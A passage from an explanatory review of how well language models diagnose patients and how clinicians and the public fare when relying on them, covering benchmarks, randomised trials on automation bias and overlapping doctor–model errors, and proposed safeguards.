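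The benchmark appeared in August 2026, but most of the 13 models tested were old or small. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best on the look-alike pairs, getting 37% right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 31% and Llama 3.3 70B got 20%. Tossing a coin for each patient would give 25%. On the pairs that looked different, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, did best with 40%, while GPT-4o got 30%.

The models were strongly inclined to answer that the disease was absent. GPT-4o was right about 85% of patients without the disease in question but only 50% of those with it. Its stated confidence was more informative than its answers. Lowering the confidence needed for a "yes" from 50% to just under 50% increased the share of patients with the disease that it recognised from 52% in that analysis to about 65%. Some of the missed diagnoses therefore came from a badly chosen threshold, which is easy to correct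 if there are patients whose diagnoses are known to set it with.

The most common type of error, at 34%, was failing to combine pieces of evidence that were decisive only together. It made up nearly half of the errors by the stronger general models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which rarely missed an important measurement altogether.

The scores probably understate what models can do. The correct answers came from diagnoses recorded over the whole intensive care stay, so some diseases may not yet have been detectable in the first day's measurements. Some of the figures also look unreliable. Mistral-7B was reportedly right about both patients in 28% of the pairs that looked different, but right about only 16% of the individual patients. These figures can't both be correct if they describe the same pairs.

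### Rare diseases

Models have few examples of rare diseases to learn from. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on skin conditions from 6,354 published cases. The best model, MedGemma-27B, named the correct disease in 26% of cases. The smaller MedGemma-4B did so in 13%, which the paper contrasts with the 72% that MedGemma had achieved on common conditions.

Rarity can't explain the whole difference, because the 72% came from a test with 79 possible answers, while the published cases covered 2,101 conditions. Also, the most frequent diagnoses in the new set were basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, which are among the most common skin cancers, so many of the cases must have been unusual forms of common diseases. No frontier model was tested, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

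Fine-tuning on about 5,000 of the cases raised MedGemma-27B's accuracy on other cases by about half, and MedGemma-4B's to two and a half times its earlier level. This improvement is expected from Kahneman and Klein's second condition, practice with feedback, and suggests that some of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable examples.

### Choosing what to find out

A doctor meeting a new patient has no complete record to read. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) measured how much this affects models' diagnoses by presenting the same cases in two ways. The model either saw all the information at once or started with a brief description and had to question the patient, request examinations and order tests. The table shows how often its first-choice diagnosis was correct.

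| Model | All information supplied | Had to ask for information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52% | 23% |

The models had the same medical knowledge both times, so the drop of 29 to 38 points came mostly from how they gathered and used information. Memory might explain a little of the drop, because the cases came from published reports and a model is more likely to recognise one from a full description than from a few symptoms. These models date from 2025 and, unlike the system that Nori and colleagues built, worked without a special harness.

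Braitsch and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026 on 20 blood-cancer cases that a specialist had invented so that no model could have read them. Each case had three rounds, from a first visit through hospital tests to a detailed analysis of the cancer. The model could ask for one piece of information at a time and decided when to stop and give a diagnosis and treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall of the 32 models, at 68%.

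In each of the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the third, they obtained only 26%, and some asked for just one or two items. That round contained the genetic results that distinguish subtypes of a cancer and the details of earlier treatments. A model that doesn't read those details could recommend a drug that has already failed.

Models that obtained more of the information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that asking more would raise a given model's score, because more capable models may be better at both asking and diagnosing. The comparison by Chiu and colleagues is stronger evidence because they tested each model under both conditions.

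### Committing too early

In medicine, premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a rare benign nail tumour. A model's leading diagnosis was initially melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and it remained so after a magnified view of the nail, an MRI scan and a tissue sample had all pointed to something benign.

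The researchers gave this model the information in stages without it having to ask, so its error was failing to revise its first diagnosis. The best of 15 models, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, gave a fully correct final diagnosis in 34% of 1,089 difficult published cases. Many other answers were partly correct, such as those that named the right kind of disease but not the exact one. More written reasoning didn't reliably help, and the reasoning versions of three Qwen3-VL models did slightly worse overall than the ordinary versions.

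Braitsch and colleagues also report that early errors tended to persist. In 323 runs, a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and the final diagnosis remained so in 66% of them. But the required answer became more exact with each round. Half of the runs that started with a correct diagnosis ended with a wrong or incomplete one, usually because the model named the right cancer without its full subtype, so the 66% reflects both persistent errors and imprecise answers.

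The best models usually corrected their initial errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' failures to the biases of inexperienced doctors, but a search of the models' written reasoning found such biases or other errors in only 9% of 1,008 records. Stopping too early is easier to detect from the models' actions than from their written reasoning.

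### When another test is worth ordering

A model should stop testing when no affordable test could improve the decision about treatment, not just when one diagnosis has become very likely. In the earlier example, suppose that only a test can reveal the finding, and that treating a patient for disease B adds 8 units of health if the patient has B but removes 2 units if the patient has A. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of B exceeds 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%.

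Without the test, the probability of B is 10%, so the best choice is to treat nobody. With the test, doctors would treat the 98 patients who have the finding. The average gain over all 1,000 patients is:

(80 × 8 − 18 × 2) / 1,000 ≈ 0.60 units per patient

The test is worth ordering if its costs and risks are smaller than the gain from testing. A model that skips the test because disease A is 90% likely will be right about the disease nine times in ten, but it will lose that entire gain.

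Now suppose the treatment benefits a patient with B by only 1 unit and harms a patient with A by 5. The probability of B would then have to exceed 83% to justify treatment. The finding raises it only to 82%, so doctors would treat nobody whatever the test showed, and the test would have no value for this decision. More testing is therefore not always better, and Chiu and colleagues count excessive testing among the failures they observed.

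For this calculation, the model has to rank diseases and also estimate how likely each test result is and what each treatment would do. If it is overconfident in its first diagnosis, it will therefore underestimate how useful further tests are.

### From the diagnosis to the treatment

A correct diagnosis doesn't determine the treatment, which may also depend on the disease's subtype, the patient's other illnesses and the drugs already tried. In the blood-cancer cases, the models averaged 67% for diagnosis and 59% for treatment. The treatment score measured how closely a plan matched one that specialists had written, including the purpose and urgency of each step. Treatment guidelines differ between countries, as Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge, so some plans may have lost marks for differences that didn't make them worse.

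Average scores are also a poor measure of the most dangerous recommendations. In the Johannesburg study, between 10% and 18% of each model's cases scored below the threshold Bassett and colleagues used for severe risk to the patient, compared with 22% for ward doctors. Some of these low scores may reflect mistakes by the specialist panels.

Neither study observed what happened to patients after a model chose their treatment. The blood-cancer patients were imaginary, and the safety scores in Johannesburg were a jury's estimates of harm. A high score shows that a model agrees with specialists, but not that it correctly predicts recovery, side effects or death. Hospital records alone aren't enough to test those predictions, because of the confounding in the earlier example of treated and untreated patients.

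Medical text often lacks feedback on outcomes, but randomised trials provide it. Researchers could ask models to forecast clinical trials, as Vivalt did with economic experiments. A model would predict how patients in each group would fare, and the results would show how accurate its predictions were.

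## What happens when clinicians and patients rely on the model

A model's diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it correctly. The studies in the previous section mostly measured models working alone, and a doctor or patient who uses the same model may do much worse. In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested this with difficult written cases. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors with ordinary reference works had a median of 74%. Yet access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the doctors' scores, as summarized in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025).

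### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite available evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by prescribing a drug that the patient's record shows is dangerous, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no warning.

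*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate mistakes into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

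| | Correct advice throughout | Wrong advice on three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If these averages cover all six cases and the harm fell only on the three with mistakes, reasoning scores on those three dropped by about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the drop may come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline.

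Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%.

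A good system would give wrong advice much less often than participants received it in these experiments. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an image model for lung pathology in which the displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Readers lost accuracy by adopting the wrong answer in 12 of those 120.

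A rise in average accuracy is weak evidence that advice is safe. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students' accuracy rose 13.0 points when an image model was right and fell 9.6 points when it was wrong. At those rates, their average accuracy would rise even if the model were right only 45% of the time.

### Why convincing reasons can make it worse

A language model can write equally orderly reasons for a right answer and a wrong one, so its tone doesn't warn a doctor the way a colleague's hesitation or muddled reasons would. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an AI system when its answer is harder to verify.

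The closest evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). They built CORA, a harness that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers, and ran it on Llama 4 Scout. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 skin-disease questions. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the citations supported them, and could change their own answers. The table shows what the doctors did when a doctor and CORA disagreed and one of the two was right.

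| | Doctor thought a citation supported CORA | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the citations was reasonable on average, since CORA was right on 93% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But it also led doctors to give up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Doctors who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

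Explaining an AI's answer doesn't necessarily help clinicians catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

### Where assistance reduced errors

CORA still did more good than harm. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No group reviewed its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the answers.

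Everett and colleagues used the same written cases as the 2024 trial, but with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. It gave its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's and criticised both. The study randomised 70 US doctors to see the model's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. The model alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores. The collaborative design may not explain all of the improvement over the 2024 trial, because only 8% of these doctors were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

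The largest test with real patients took place in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without GPT-4o. The model read each patient's record as the officer wrote it and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

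Experts more often judged the diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when clinical officers had the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model (95% interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same network, in which an almost identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment.

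Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem in these clinics than following bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, and the experts judged 72% of their responses to the alerts unjustified. Training that only warned clinicians against trusting the model could lead them to ignore more good advice.

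In all three studies, the model received the whole case, either pasted in or read from the record, rather than someone's summary. The advice also concerned a specific decision the clinician was making at the time. These shared features could plausibly explain the gains, but no trial isolated them. The wider evidence is also uncertain. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled two studies of overall clinical scores and found an average gain of 4.9 points, but the expected range in a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

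### People who consult a chatbot themselves

Members of the public have more trouble than doctors giving a model the right information and judging its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

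When given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than people without an assigned model. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without an assigned model.

In the conversations, some accuracy was lost before the model answered and the rest afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. After the model answered, people failed to pick out the relevant suggestions. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which only about a third were correct. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described symptoms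 of a dangerous kind of brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But neither medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do, so higher scores on such tests wouldn't show that the problem had gone away.

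A chatbot that leads the conversation can recover some of the missing information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomised 13,917 Fitbit app users who reported symptoms to five versions of a Gemini chatbot. Four versions interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and they were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. In 517 cases, the chatbot's list of five diagnoses was right more often than lists by clinicians who read the same conversation. However, the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, and the study judged both lists against diagnoses that users reported.

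The Fitbit study scored the chatbot's list but not what people did next, so it addresses only the information lost before the model answers. Having a doctor read the conversation might help with what happens after that. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a small study of 98 patients in Boston who talked to a chatbot before an appointment. Doctors monitored the conversations and received the transcripts. The chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases.

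### When doctor and model miss the same cases

A model can catch a doctor's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Let d and m be the error rates of the doctor and the model, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then:

P(both wrong) = d · m + ρ · √(d(1 − d) · m(1 − m))

If a clinician and the model each miss 10% of cases, both miss the same case 1% + 9% × ρ of the time, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That is 10 in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and 100 in 1,000 if their errors coincide completely (ρ = 1), because the model then catches none of the cases the clinician misses.

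*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) explains why doctors and models might err on the same cases. Some cases are hard for everyone, and a model trained on medical text may absorb the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Even when a doctor errs because of tiredness and a model errs by inventing a reference, both errors can occur on the same case. In a 1986 experiment, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. However, a 2025 comparison on 2,133 written cases found that models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled doctors' errors. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model is.

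To measure overlap, Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record each clinician's diagnosis before the clinician sees the model's, run the model on the same information, and score both against a reference diagnosis. Their hypothetical example has 1,000 patients.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
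| All | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If their errors were independent, the clinicians and the model would both be wrong about 7 or so of the 1,000 patients (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000). They are both wrong about 15, about twice as many, even though the correlation between their errors is only 0.10. Still, the model is right about 80 of the 95 patients the clinicians got wrong.

A correct answer from the model helps only if the clinician accepts it. Suppose doctor and model each miss 10% of cases independently, and doctors respond to disagreement as they did with CORA, accepting 64% of correct advice and giving up 35% of their own correct answers when the model is wrong. Each kind of disagreement occurs in 9% of cases, so the doctors' error rate becomes:

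10% − 0.64 × 9% + 0.35 × 9% ≈ 7.4%

This is better than 10%, but far from the 1% that they could reach by always recognising which answer was right.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

Clinicians who let a model do the reasoning may get worse at it themselves, which would leave them less able to catch the model's mistakes or to work when it is unavailable. For language models, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* bases its warnings largely on viewpoint and survey papers, along with experiments suggesting that trainees can generate fewer hypotheses of their own when answers are convenient. A trainee who proposes fewer diagnoses while a model is available hasn't necessarily lost the ability to propose them.

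*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes research that tracked AI-assisted diagnosis and critical thinking over time, but relied on people's own ratings of both. Such ratings can't show whether diagnoses became less accurate.

The trials described here also don't settle whether using a model erodes clinicians' skills. The sessions in Pakistan and the United States lasted little more than an hour. The Kenyan trial ran for about three months, and Agweyu and colleagues name loss of skill as an open risk. A direct test would measure clinicians' unaided accuracy before and after months of using a model, and compare the change with that in similar clinicians who hadn't used one.

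### How well the proposed safeguards work

Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's keeps the two opinions separate, provided the model also answers before seeing the doctor's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the model along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering these diagnoses, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A harness can prevent the problem by withholding the doctor's answer until the model has given its own.

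Answering first doesn't stop doctors from deferring to the model afterwards, since doctors using CORA always answered first and still deferred. It may also lower their scores. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who answered first, although overall scores didn't differ significantly. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. In their example, at least 140 of every 1,000 patients would need this further review, which many hospitals couldn't provide.

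A model's stated uncertainty helps only if it is informative, and models are often overconfident. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a randomised study of 227 radiologists. An image model outperformed most of them, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the model was confident and the radiologist was unsure, while uncertain recommendations did harm. Showing a recommendation with a low confidence score may therefore be worse than showing no recommendation.

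Rajpurkar proposed a form of abstention for this reason. The model would handle cases where it is confident, and clinicians would handle the rest. Clinicians would see the model's advice only when they were unsure. This would spare them unhelpful advice, but a clinician who was confident and wrong would not see advice that might have corrected them. Clinicians might also take a lack of advice as reassurance and make errors of omission. To avoid this, the system should display a notice that it has not assessed the case.

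Testing a model on the hospital's own patients accounts for population differences that a published benchmark can't, but it takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Specialists would have to establish a reference diagnosis for every case, and the hospital would have to repeat the audit after each major change to the model. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

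A worse model can also score better on the ratio. If a model were wrong about 20% of patients, independently of the clinicians in the example, it would pass the test even though it would share 19 errors per 1,000 patients with them, compared with 15 for the rejected model. Amoei and colleagues therefore also require a minimum accuracy. A hospital should compare the number of shared errors as well as the ratio. Amoei and colleagues recommend a further audit with clinicians using the model, because comparing separate answers can't show whether clinicians will accept its corrections or adopt its mistakes.
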